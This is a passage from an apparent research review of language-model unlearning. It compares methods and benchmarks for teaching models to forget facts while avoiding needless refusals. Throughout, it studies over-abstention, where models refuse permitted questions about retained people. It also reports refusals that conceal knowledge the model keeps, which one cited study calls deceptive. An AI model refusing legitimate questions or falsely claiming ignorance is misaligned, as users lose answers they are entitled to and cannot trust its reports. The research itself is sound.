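Their method also starts by making the model more likely to refuse, but without refusal targets. They compared the model's internal activations on forget-set questions with its activations on questions about computer-generated faces absent from its training data, then adjusted one weight matrix to bring the first set of activations closer to the second. They then trained the model with GRPO, using boundary examples chosen from the retain set for their similarity to the forget set.

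In this version of the reward, an answer to a boundary example earns 1 if it matches the reference, 0.5 if it is close, and 0.1 if it is wrong and unrelated, while a needless refusal earns 0. On the forget set, a refusal earns 1 and the correct answer earns 0, whereas RULE can give partial credit for revealing a fact.

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B after training to forget 5% of the people. The first three columns are ROUGE-L scores. The last column is a rating from 0 to 5 for the replies to forget questions, with higher marks for refusals that suit the question and don't reveal the answer.

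| Training | Forget set | Retain set | Real celebrities | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.570 | 0.430 | – |
| Activation steering only | 0.577 | 0.556 | 0.430 | 0.38 |
| Full method | 0.398 | 0.540 | 0.398 | 3.01 |
| Full method, half the boundary set unrelated | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 | – |
| Full method, whole boundary set unrelated | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.24 | – |
| No boundary set | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.275 | 4.18 |

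Without the boundary set, the retain score fell as far as the forget score. The model's refusals were the best of any run, so it had not broken down into gibberish, and refusals probably account for most of the lost answers. This matches the view's prediction that refusals spread to questions about everyone if training rewards only refusals.

Guang and colleagues also replaced the boundary examples with samples unrelated to the task. Training on these samples protected retained answers only slightly better than using no boundary set, and it did worse on real celebrities. The examples apparently have to resemble the forget questions to have much effect.

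The retain score is an imperfect test because the boundary examples made up 27.3% of the retain set, so the model may have done well partly on questions it was trained on. The celebrity score is a better test. The full method scored 0.398 on it, compared with 0.24 with an unrelated boundary set and 0.275 with no boundary set.

Guang and colleagues also write that they added GRPO because steering alone leads to "unnecessary refusals on the retain set", but their scores show little sign of this. Steering lowered the retain score by only 0.014, and a refusal quality of 0.38 suggests that the model rarely refused even the forget questions. In a separate check on the 4-billion-parameter model, steering led to refusals in at most 8% of sampled replies. Steering seems mainly to provide a few refusals for GRPO to reward, and the risk of over-abstention seems to arise during GRPO.

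### Hard cases near the boundary

RULE keeps sampling replies to every training question, including those the model already handles well. When all the replies to a question earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the sampling is wasted. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ReRULE. Early in training, ReRULE stores groups of replies with a low average reward, and it trains on them again later. Because the model has changed since it wrote those replies, ReRULE reweights them by how likely the current model is to produce them. The extra training adds 5–11% to the total time.

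On RWKU, ReRULE lowered the score on target questions from RULE's 27.7 to 24.2 and raised the overall neighbour score from 73.7 to 74.1. The neighbour score on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 76.2 to 79.5, but the score on direct questions, the format most prone to needless refusals, fell from 71.3 to 68.8.

The gain was larger on MUSE-Books, which tests whether a model can forget the Harry Potter novels but keep related knowledge. The retain score was 46.3 for RULE and 56.2 for ReRULE. But Zhang, Jin and colleagues had reported 55.6 for RULE on the same benchmark, slightly above the original model's 55.2. The two RULE scores differ by almost as much as the reported improvement. A control run that stored replies at random also scored 46.3, which suggests choosing the hard cases matters within this set of experiments.

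TOFU's 1% task left little room for improvement. RULE and ReRULE both had a ROUGE-L of 0.13 on the forget set, with utilities of 0.615 and 0.608. Ordinary IDK fine-tuning had a higher utility, 0.632, and forgot almost as much, with a ROUGE-L of 0.18. Pang and colleagues did not test the 5% and 10% tasks, where ordinary refusal training collapsed in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

Both papers on reinforcement learning define a "false refusal" risk, the probability that the model refuses a retained question, and derive upper bounds on it. Refusal fine-tuning includes no retained examples, so its bound assumes the worst case, in which the model refuses every retained question. The measured effect was much milder, as the refusal stage kept a neighbour score of 77.4 out of 87.6. The bounds don't cover fine-tuning with a retain loss, which is the more relevant comparison. The experiments score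 retained questions with ROUGE-L, so they don't show how many of the remaining losses are needless refusals.

The examples that Pang and colleagues print from MUSE-Books also show a limit of teaching by name. The model should refuse one hard question, about how long Snape has been teaching at Hogwarts, and answer another, about the name of the dragon that Hagrid kept illegally. Both concern characters from the same novels, so a rule about which names to refuse would have to separate Snape from Hagrid. When an unlearning request covers only some facts about a subject, swapping one name for another can't show the model which facts to refuse.

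## The view that knowledge should be removed before refusal is taught

Penalizing needless refusals and swapping names are both meant to limit when the model refuses, but they leave in place the facts it was supposed to forget. Gu and colleagues and *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* treat those remaining facts as the underlying problem. On their account, IDK fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse without removing what it knows.

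On this view, models over-abstain because a habit of refusing spreads more easily than the loss of particular facts, since the same refusal fits a question about anyone. Chat models have already learned to decline some questions about people they don't know. If the facts were removed first, that existing behaviour might produce the refusals, and the model would need little or no new refusal training.

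### Knowledge behind the refusal

In hazardous-biology tests by Gu and colleagues, Zephyr-7B refused open questions after training they label IDK+AP, but still did well on multiple choice. They call such refusals "shallow and deceptive".

Their Llama-3-8B run is less clear. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%, but the model refused only 15% of open questions, up from 6% before training. This is stronger evidence that refusal training leaves knowledge in place than that refusals hide it.

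The label IDK+AP may also be misleading, because the training details describe ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on refusals and don't mention the AP loss. One of the refusals, "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", declines the question without claiming ignorance, so a model that gives this reply and then picks the right option hasn't contradicted itself.

TOFU gives cleaner evidence that the knowledge remains. After Yuan and colleagues applied IDK+AP to the 10% task, the model's replies to forget-set questions shared almost no words with the stored answers, but those answers still had an average probability of 0.70.

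### Teaching refusal second

Gu and colleagues also scrambled the model's representations with RMU before training it to refuse. The resulting model, RMU+IDK, refused 63% of the open questions, but it maintained only about two-fifths of those refusals when asked whether it was sure it didn't know. Removing the knowledge first therefore didn't make the refusals stable.

For over-abstention, the more relevant test is a set of general-knowledge questions.

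| Zephyr-7B | General questions answered correctly | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,591 | 99.0% |
| IDK+AP | 1,502 | 26.6% |
| RMU | 1,597 | 98.4% |
| RMU+IDK | 1,512 | 86.8% |
| RMU+ReVa | 1,592 | 94.6% |

Refusal training reduced the number of correct answers by 89 when the knowledge was intact and by 85 when RMU had come first. If intact knowledge made refusals spread, the second loss should be clearly smaller. This is only indirect evidence because the count doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers, but it compares the two orders directly and shows almost no difference.

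The instruction-following score, measured on common-sense questions, is better when knowledge is removed first. But the second stage of RMU+IDK mixed 2,200 ordinary questions with 4,800 refusals in each epoch, and the description of IDK+AP mentions no such mixture. The ordinary questions alone could have kept the score from falling. The two methods may also differ in training length, since Gu and colleagues give two epochs for the second stage in one place and five in another.

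Gu and colleagues propose ReVa, a method that teaches refusal without using refusals as training targets. They asked the RMU model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has, and averaged its internal activations just before it replied. They then trained the model to produce similar activations on forget-set text, with a heavily weighted retain loss on Wikipedia text. The resulting model refused 61% of the hazardous questions, about as many as RMU+IDK, and lost no correct answers on general questions.

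This suggests that how refusal is taught affects its spread more than whether the knowledge is gone. But ReVa depended on the earlier removal. When it was applied to the original model at the same layer, the model refused only 2.4% of the questions. ReVa was too weak to change confident answers but strong enough once RMU had disrupted them, so removal may help by allowing gentler refusal training.

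### Smoothing attention before the answer

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* combines a different kind of removal with IDK+AP. A language model's attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. The method makes a frozen copy of the model with flatter weights:

attention weights = softmax( QKᵀ / (τ√d) )

Q and K are the matrices the model compares to score earlier tokens, d is the length of their vectors, and τ is a temperature. Setting τ to 1 gives the original model, and a higher value spreads attention more evenly. On TOFU answers, raising τ made factual words much less likely but had a smaller effect on grammatical words such as "is" and "the". Training then teaches the model to imitate the copy's predictions on the forget set, so it should lose the facts but still write coherent sentences.

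The table gives results for smoothing with a GD retain loss. All scores are out of 100. The forgetting score is a harmonic mean, so it isn't comparable with the forget efficacy that Yuan and colleagues report.

| TOFU task | IDK+AP: utility | IDK+AP: forgetting | With smoothing: utility | With smoothing: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75.7 | 60.3 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| 5% | 75.2 | 60.9 | 76.2 | 83.5 |
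| 10% | 74.2 | 61.3 | 75.6 | 86.9 |

One of the five numbers in the forgetting score is one minus the probability of the stored answer. Going by the figures of Yuan and colleagues, this number is only about 0.3 for IDK+AP, although its replies reveal almost nothing. Much of the 26-point gain on the 10% task therefore probably comes from making the hidden answer less likely. Supporters of the view recommend this, and it did not reduce utility.

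The experiment is only weak evidence about over-abstention, though, because IDK+AP alone had already kept nearly all of the original model's utility of 75.9, leaving smoothing at most 1.6 points to recover. A more informative test would add smoothing to IDK+GD, whose utility on the same task was 5.3. If the refusals then stopped spreading without the AP loss, the improvement could be attributed to removal.

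### Separate objectives for forgetting and refusing

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* comes closest to testing this view, using image-text models. Its method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), uses separate losses for forgetting, refusing and retaining. But FASD trains the model on all three losses together, so it doesn't remove knowledge before teaching refusal.

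The forgetting loss acts only on the words that carry the fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it lowers the probability of "Jasper Norwood" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. For the tokens t of that span, the loss is

L(span) = −(2/β) · average of Σₜ log σ( −β · log[p(t) / p₀(t)] )

where p is the model in training and p₀ is the frozen original. This is the NPO loss applied to a few tokens, and its push weakens as the fact becomes less likely.

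The refusal loss works like FASD's retain loss, in which a frozen copy guides replies that the model writes itself, but the copy's prompt states that the copy has no information about the person instead of giving the correct answer. If the model has already written "Jasper", even this copy tends to continue with "Norwood", so the program blocks the tokens of the forgotten answer before using the copy as a guide.

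The researchers then removed one part at a time, using Qwen3-VL-8B and a benchmark of fictional people with portraits. Guang and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning method on the same benchmark. The "forced" column gives accuracy on forgotten facts when the model had to choose one of four options and could not refuse.

| Training | Forgotten facts, forced | Retained facts | Needless refusals on retained questions |
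|---|---|---|---|
| Full FASD | 15.8% | 62.3% | 1.2% |
| No forgetting loss | 50.0% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| No refusal loss | 58.3% | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| No retain loss | 8.3% | 2.2% | 100.0% |

Without the forgetting loss, many of the facts remained in the model, but it refused slightly fewer retained questions. Accuracy on retained questions fell by 13 points, which supports training the losses together, but needless refusals, at 0.5%, were too rare to explain the fall.

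It is also hard to tell from the first three rows which loss removes the knowledge. Forced accuracy was 64.2% before unlearning. The forgetting loss without the refusal loss lowered it by only 6 points, and the refusal loss without the forgetting loss lowered it by 14, but the two together lowered it by 48. Learning to refuse therefore seems to be part of how FASD removes knowledge.

The full model's 15.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which could mean that it had learned to avoid the right option. But its accuracy averaged over four orderings of the options was 27.7%, close to chance, so it did seem unable to recall the facts on these questions. Forgetting was weaker on a separate test set with reworded questions and altered portraits, where accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%.

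### Removing facts with no refusal target

If teaching a refusal is the risky step, a developer could skip it. Yuan and colleagues propose an untargeted method, ME+GD, that trains the model towards maximum uncertainty on the forget set. For each token, the loss is the KL divergence from the model's prediction P to a uniform distribution U over all K tokens in the vocabulary:

KL(P, U) = Σ P · log(P · K) = log K − H(P)

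H(P) is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when every token is equally likely. Minimising the loss therefore maximises entropy. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss has a minimum of zero, at which the training pressure stops. Yuan and colleagues apply the loss to the question as well as the answer, because leaving out the question made results on the retain set less stable.

On TOFU's 5% task, ME+GD scored 0.88 ROUGE-L on the retain set, while IDK+GD scored 0.01 with the same retain loss. This is the best evidence that forgetting facts can spread less than refusing does. But suppression doesn't always spread less, since gradient ascent with GD scored 0.03.

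The entropy loss also has a small gradient at first, which could explain some of the benefit. If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among 32,000 others, the gradient with respect to the token scores has a total size of about 0.3. The equivalent for the IDK loss is about 2 when the refusal is still very unlikely. Yuan and colleagues reduced the entropy gradient further by multiplying the forget loss by 0.1, although they found that utility barely depended on this weight.

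The comparison with IDK+AP on real people is closer:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | IDK+AP | ME+GD |
|---|---|---|
| Utility on held-out people | 0.531 | 0.490 |
| Held-out replies passing the factual check | 175 of 400 | 196 of 400 |
| Probability of held-out answers | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 0.336 | 0.485 |
| TriviaQA with LoRA | 0.471 | 0.436 |

IDK+AP has the higher utility, but ME+GD answered more of the held-out questions correctly. ME+GD's utility is lower because it gives the reference answers low probability, which pulls down the harmonic mean. On TriviaQA, ME+GD nearly matched the original model's score of 0.511 and was well ahead of IDK+AP. But IDK+AP was trained at twice the learning rate, and with LoRA it scored higher than ME+GD. ME+GD's advantage on TriviaQA may therefore come more from how far training moved the weights than from the absence of a refusal target.

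Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, found that a model can start refusing questions without being trained on refusals. They generated 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person to forget and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give every option the same probability. A KL retain loss kept the model's choices unchanged on questions about 100 celebrities. The trained model declined to answer 92.7% of open-ended questions about the forgotten people, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information on Benedetto Varchi."

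These refusals did not spread far beyond their target. On questions about 100 people absent from training, ROUGE-L was 90.3, compared with 91.2 for the original model, so few of the answers can have been needless refusals. The model also still answered open questions about other facts from the same Wikipedia pages, such as where the village of Rantzau is. In the format used for training, however, accuracy on those neighbouring facts fell from 76.7% to 63.2%.

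This result fits the idea that a chat model already has a learned response to unfamiliar names. However, Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model said it had no information, so the response wasn't entirely spontaneous. TOFU models may not behave this way, because they have just learned to answer thousands of questions about obscure authors. The TOFU model that was never trained on the forget set mostly invented answers instead of declining.

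### Does hidden knowledge cause the spread?

These studies show that refusals can spread and knowledge can survive in the same kind of training, but none shows that the surviving knowledge causes the spread. Two results suggest that it doesn't. IDK+AP left the forgotten TOFU answers highly probable but largely stopped refusals from spreading, so intact knowledge isn't enough to make them spread. A model trained with FASD without its retain loss refused every retained question even though it could no longer pick out the forgotten facts, so refusals can also spread without intact knowledge.

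A weaker version of the view could still be right. Removing knowledge first might reduce the amount of refusal training required, as the ReVa results suggest, and less refusal training should mean that refusals spread less to retained questions. To test this, researchers could apply the same IDK+GD training to two models, one trained on the forget-set facts and one not, and compare how often they refuse retained questions once both refuse forget-set questions equally often. The second model is easy to obtain with TOFU, because the authors in it are invented and researchers can leave some of them out of the training data.

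### When a refusal is enough

Removing facts without specifying a reply also has a drawback, because the model may respond with nonsense or guesses. After five epochs of ME+GD on TOFU's 10% task, the model answered a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents with fragments of words in several alphabets. When FASD was used without its refusal loss, GPT-4o-mini gave the replies 4.9 out of 5 for not revealing the answer but 1.1 for refusing appropriately, a score reserved for wrong or unsupported guesses. Such guesses may be worse for the person they describe than a refusal that hides the truth.

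Many developers may need only the refusal. If a company runs the model itself and the request concerns a few private facts, keeping those facts from users matters most. Hidden knowledge matters more when the information is dangerous or when others can download and retrain the model.

Even the modest goal requires refusals that the model maintains when questioned. After plain refusal training in tests by Gu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B maintained only 35% of its refusals when asked to confirm them. Their most stable combination applied ReVa after BLUR, a variant of RMU that better protects retained knowledge. The resulting model refused 64% of the hazardous questions and maintained nearly all of those refusals, so removing knowledge first may be worthwhile for reliability even if it does little to limit the spread of refusals.

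## Whether topic, name or question form carries the refusal

Refusals spread to questions that resemble the forget set, and the resemblance that matters could be topic, name or question form. For example, "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" asks about a Florentine historian of the 1500s. It shares a topic with questions about other Italian historians, a name with any sentence that mentions Varchi, and a form with questions about anyone else's birth. The table shows what a model would do under each hypothesis after learning to refuse the Varchi question.

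| Question the model should answer | Refusals follow subject | Refusals follow the name | Refusals follow form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city employed the historian Leonardo Bruni as its chancellor? | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| What is the French for "Benedetto Varchi is late"? | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| When was Donald Trump born? | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

Which boundary examples a developer should collect depends on what triggers the refusal. If topic matters most, the examples should be questions about people in the same profession or on linked Wikipedia pages. If question form matters most, the same questions about unrelated people would work better, and they are easier to write. If only the name mattered, there would be little over-abstention to fix, because few retained questions mention a forgotten person. Over-abstention is more common than that, so the name can't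 be the only cue, but it could be one of several.

### Separating subject from form

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, built neighbour sets that separate subject from form. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget the answers to 150 questions about real people and tested it on three kinds of retained question:

- 182 questions about entities closely linked to the forgotten people;
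- 150 questions about people in similar professions;
- 212 questions worded like those in the forget set.

To compare wording, they had a language model replace names, dates, organisations, titles and awards with a placeholder. They then calculated Levenshtein similarity by dividing the number of single-character edits needed to turn one question into the other by the length of the longer question, and subtracting the result from one. A score of at least 0.75 counted as similar and 0.4 or less as different. The linked and same-profession questions had to be different in form from the forget set, so they could resemble it only in subject.

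Chang and Lee tested two methods that use refusal targets, IDK fine-tuning and DPO, and two that don't, gradient ascent and NPO. They tuned all four to a similar forget efficacy, between 0.65 and 0.75. The table gives the share of its original utility that the model lost on each set, calculated from their scores for runs without a retain loss.

| Method | Linked entities | Similar professions | Similar wording |
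|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| IDK fine-tuning | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

The questions with similar wording lost the most under every method, and Chang and Lee conclude that form matters more than subject. The gap is 8 to 9 points for the two suppression methods but only 3 to 5 points for IDK fine-tuning, which caused a loss of more than 70% on every set of questions. The IDK run lasted only about ten updates, and its forget efficacy was the lowest of the four methods.

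Even that small gap may be partly an artefact of different starting scores. The similarly worded questions started with the highest utility, 0.77 compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for the other sets. If a model refused everything and scored 0.17 on all three sets, its relative loss would still be about 2 points larger on the similarly worded questions. Utility also doesn't measure how often a model refuses.

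Chang and Lee write that similarly worded questions also lost more utility on TOFU, but their detailed scores show the opposite for three of the four methods. With IDK fine-tuning, utility fell by 64% on similarly worded questions and by 71% on the others. Swapped column labels would explain the contradiction. Each set had only 34 questions, so the TOFU results would be weak evidence even without the contradiction.

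### Companies, products and paraphrases

If subject mattered most, a model trained to refuse questions about people should refuse questions about other people more often than questions about companies. Chang and Lee tested this with similarly worded questions about five kinds of subject. After IDK fine-tuning, utility fell least for people, by 77%, compared with 86% for companies and fictional characters, 88% for creative works and 91% for products. Questions about people had the highest starting score, so they would have lost the most if all five scores had fallen to the same floor.

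This is a problem for the subject hypothesis, although the scores call for some caution. The same table gives identical results for gradient ascent and NPO in all four non-human categories, which suggests a copying error. The IDK row has no such duplicates.

If the form hypothesis is right and the exact wording triggers the refusal, rewording a retained question should help. Chang and Lee had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question and kept only questions that the original model answered correctly. With NPO, paraphrases of the similarly worded questions still lost 9 points more than paraphrases of the others. With IDK fine-tuning, the two groups ended with almost the same utility, 0.155 and 0.150, so the 2-point gap between their losses comes entirely from their different starting scores.

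The NPO result suggests that refusal may also depend on the kind of fact requested, which the three hypotheses leave out. "When was Varchi born?" and "What is Varchi's date of birth?" differ in wording but ask for the same thing. Questions chosen because their wording is similar to the forget set's will mostly ask for the same kinds of fact, and paraphrasing them doesn't change that. Separating the effect of wording from the effect of the kind of fact would take questions that keep the sentence pattern but ask for a different attribute, such as "When was Varchi married?"

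### Similar wording in the retain loss

Chang and Lee also used each neighbour set in turn for the retain loss. Averaged over the four unlearning methods, training with GD on similarly worded questions limited the drop on that set to 47%, compared with 61–62% when training on either of the other two retain sets. With KL, the advantage was about half as large.

The average flatters refusal training. These are the utilities for IDK fine-tuning with GD alone:

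| Examples in the retain loss | Linked entities | Similar professions | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| No retain loss | 0.199 | 0.190 | 0.174 |
| Linked entities | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| Similar professions | 0.166 | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Similar wording | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.257 |

Similarly worded examples gave the best result on two of the three sets and nearly tied for best on the third, so they are the better choice if a developer can collect only one kind. But the model still lost two-thirds of its utility on questions of the same form it had trained on. With KL, the same examples left its utility on those questions at 0.161, slightly lower than with no retain loss.

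DPO benefited much more. Without a retain loss, its utility on similarly worded questions was 0.135. GD raised this to 0.373 when the retain data covered similar professions, 0.407 when it covered linked entities and 0.474 when it used similar wording. Most of the improvement came from using any retain loss, and matching the question form added a smaller amount.

### Neighbours chosen by Wikipedia links

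Other researchers have chosen neighbours by subject. In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) took 20 of the most popular people on Wikipedia as targets. For each target, they looked at people whose pages linked to the target's page and were linked from it, and chose the ten whose pages had the most views over the previous three years. Some people were neighbours of several targets, so there were 144 neighbours in all. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn the pages into 15,651 questions to forget and 90,954 to retain.

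Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to unlearn one person at a time, and the scores were averaged over five people. IDK fine-tuning alone reduced retain quality from 51.2 to 3.5. Retain quality is the harmonic mean of six scores on neighbours and general instructions. Retain training on both kinds of data brought it back to 46.1, but forget quality fell from 84.3 to 71.9.

Choi and colleagues then left out the neighbour questions and trained only on the general instructions. Averaged over five unlearning methods, forgetting was about as good, but retain quality was much worse. They compare these questions to "hard positives", close cases that help a model learn where the boundary lies.

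That comparison shows that nearby examples help, but not whether they help because of their subject or the form of their questions. The neighbours were all people, and GPT-4o wrote their questions in the same way as the questions about the targets, so they matched the forget set in both. A set of questions in the same style about random people with no links to the targets would have separated the two effects.

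In a smaller comparison, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced purpose-built neighbour examples with general Wikipedia text. The average neighbour score fell by 1.9 points with a GD retain loss and 1.3 with KL. Both runs used gradient ascent, so they don't show how this change would affect refusals.

Selecting neighbours by mutual links can also miss topics that unlearning may affect, as Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) describe in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*. Varchi's Wikipedia page links to Florence, but the page on Florence doesn't link back, so a rule that requires links in both directions leaves out the city. Yet forgetting where Varchi was born could well affect what the model says about Florence. The rule that every neighbour must be a person similarly leaves out companies and products, which lose more if Chang and Lee are right.

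### Direct and indirect neighbours

Bushipaka and colleagues compared two kinds of subject neighbour. Direct neighbours were topics linked from a person's page, such as a birthplace, and indirect neighbours were people in the same profession. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about 20 little-known people and their neighbours, then unlearned the 20 people. Of the unlearning methods they tested, only DPO used refusal targets.

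| Retain examples, plus 293 general questions | Forget efficacy | Utility on a mixed test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Direct neighbours (364) | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Indirect neighbours (1,144) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The choice of neighbours hardly affected utility. A DPO run that apparently used no retain examples scored 0.47, so here too having retain examples mattered far more than their type. The higher forget efficacy with indirect neighbours is probably due to longer training. The program went through the whole retain set in each epoch and repeated the forget questions to match, so the run with indirect neighbours had more than twice as many updates as the run with direct ones.

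Their advice on sampling has the same confusion. They call the usual practice of drawing one retain example per forget example ineffective, because DPO reached a forget efficacy of only 0.36 that way, compared with 0.70 when it cycled through all 1,801 retain examples. But training for four epochs took about 50 updates the first way and 900 the second. When they extended the one-to-one run to 100 epochs, it reached a forget efficacy of 0.79 and a utility of 0.78, much like the longer runs.

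The paper's method, MELU, pairs each person's forget questions only with retain questions related to that person. With DPO, it raised forget efficacy from 0.70 to 0.82 and barely changed utility, from 0.80 to 0.79. This comparison is fairer because cycling had also used the full retain set. It suggests that related pairs help a model learn what to refuse, but over-abstention in these runs was already too slight for pairing to reduce it.

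Bushipaka and colleagues list similar wording as a third kind of neighbour, but they could not build a separate set for it. Instead they asked for questions in a similar interrogative style, which averaged 40% similarity to the forget set. Chang and Lee would class most of these questions as different in form, so we can't tell from Bushipaka and colleagues' results whether form matters more than subject.

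### The same person in a question and in a sentence

Small models trained from scratch allow tighter control. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, with random attributes such as birthday, university and employer. They trained GPT-2 models of 20 to 210 million parameters on all the biographies, but on questions about only half of the people. The models learned to answer about 80% of the questions about the other half.

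During unlearning, the retain loss covered the half whose questions the model had already seen. Neither stage of training included questions about the utility group, a separate sixth of the people. Every question used one of six templates, such as "Which company did NAME work for?", so the forgotten, retained and utility groups differed only in their names and randomly chosen facts.

When the 20-million-parameter model unlearned employers, its score on the retained people never fell below 0.99. On the utility group, question-answering fell by about 25%, while biography completion fell by only 10%. Testing only the retained people would have missed this damage. The utility group had no special connection to the forgotten people, so closeness of subject can't explain the drop. Shared question form can, but questions about the retained people had the same form and the score on them barely fell.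 The model seems to have kept its answers for names it had practised on, as Llama-3 did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with real people.

The 25% figure appears to come from gradient ascent, so it measures lost answers rather than refusals. Krishnan and colleagues also trained models to reply "I don't know". Those models stopped answering questions about the forgotten people but still completed their biographies with at least 98% accuracy. Both kinds of prompt included the person's name, so the name alone can't have triggered the refusal, and the prompt also had to be a question.

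Larger chat models show a weaker version of this pattern, for example in the fill-in-the-blank tests by Jin and colleagues. When Krishnan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo to unlearn real-world facts, performance fell more on plain questions than on questions preceded by worked examples. Scores based only on the probabilities of listed options didn't fall. Similarly, TriviaQA scores fell in other studies while MMLU scores didn't.

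A model can limit its refusals to one name if it is explicitly told to. As a baseline, Choi and colleagues left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct untrained and told it in the system prompt to say it didn't know the answer to any question about the target. Retain quality was almost unchanged at 51.3, and forget quality rose from 45.5 to 64.8. The model could evidently tell the target from its neighbours, so an inability to distinguish names doesn't explain why refusals spread under IDK fine-tuning. The smaller Phi-3.5 Mini did worse, with retain quality falling from 34.9 to 26.4.

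Attempts to reverse unlearning also provide evidence on whether form or name matters more. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used suppression methods to make a model forget the full names of some TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on harmless questions. Questions of the same form about other authors restored the forgotten names more readily than different questions about the forgotten authors. This measures how easily answers return, not how refusals spread, but it suggests that updates carry over between questions of the same form even when the names differ. The researchers recommend rewording the forget questions in varied ways before unlearning, and report that this reduces the loss of utility. The outcome is less certain with refusal targets, because a model that sees refusals after many forms of question might learn to refuse questions in all those forms.

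### Names that the model recognises

Refusals may spread so evenly across subjects because they depend on whether the model recognises a name, as interpretability research on ordinary chat models suggests. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features inside Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to whether the model recognises a name. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the chat model refuse more, and strengthening the one for known names made it invent facts about people who don't exist.

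*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a "can't answer" reply are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names switch them off. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

If other chat models work the same way, refusal training could change this circuit in two places. It could weaken recognition of the forgotten names, which would limit the refusals to those names. Or it could strengthen the default refusal so much that ordinary recognition no longer switches it off. The second change would affect questions about people, companies and products alike but leave sentence completion mostly intact, which is close to the observed pattern. It may also be easier to learn, since one adjustment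 fits every example in the forget set.

For unlearned models this is still a hypothesis, because Yuan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Chang and Lee did not measure such features in their refusal-trained models. The nearest evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, whose ReVa gave hazardous questions the internal activations of unanswerable ones without harming general knowledge. That fits the idea that a refusal can stay limited to its intended subject if it depends on the model failing to recognise that subject. But Gu and colleagues imposed those activations and did not examine what ordinary IDK fine-tuning changes.

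A direct test would measure the recognition and default-refusal features for retained people before and after IDK fine-tuning. If the recognition features still activated for people the model wrongly refused to discuss, the problem would lie in the default refusal. Boundary examples should then cover many familiar names of every kind, asked about in the same form as the forget set. If the recognition features had weakened, it would be more useful to find out which names were affected and collect examples about those.

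## Whether the loss or the training questions do more to contain the spread

If a better loss can contain refusals with any reasonable retain set, the choice of boundary examples matters less. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* tests this by training with six unlearning methods on a coarse set of questions and then on a finely graded set called SUITE, using the same test for both. After coarse training, the model lost most or all of its knowledge of the subject nearest to the forgotten one, whichever method and loss were used. But the choice of loss made a large difference on more distant questions.

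These results measure correct answers, and only two of the six methods train the model to refuse, so they are indirect evidence about over-abstention.

### Retain questions at graded distances

SUITE covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each has 25 facts to forget, such as how many seconds after lift-off the shuttle Challenger broke apart. The retain questions for the Challenger topic are of four kinds:

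- Questions in 16 tiers of closeness, numbered 0 to 15. Tier 0 covers the shuttle itself apart from the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Tier 1 covers the loss of the shuttle Columbia, tier 8 the Hindenburg airship and tier 15 the International Space Station.
- Questions of the same form about unrelated subjects, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres.
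- Questions that share a word with the topic, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean.
- General knowledge, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

Training uses half of the questions in tiers 0 to 10, half of the same-form and same-word questions, and a third of the general ones. The test uses the rest, plus all of tiers 11 to 15, whose subjects never appear in training.

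The tiers are only roughly ordered by closeness to Challenger. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the order and the researchers checked it, but the Chernobyl disaster (tier 3) ranks closer to Challenger than the Apollo 11 mission does (tier 14). Tier 0 differs in kind from the others because it is the only tier about the shuttle itself.

Tier 0 has little influence on the average retain score. Judging by the reported percentages, the test appears to have 650 questions, 25 of them from tier 0. The original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered 11 of those 25 correctly, so getting all 11 wrong after unlearning would lower the average by only 1.7 points.

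### After coarse training

The coarse set follows the design of Less Prominent Facts, the dataset of historical events from *Unlearning That Lasts*. It contains direct questions about the 25 facts and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5 only. All of its questions about the shuttle Challenger are therefore ones to forget, so a model can fit the data by refusing any question about that shuttle.

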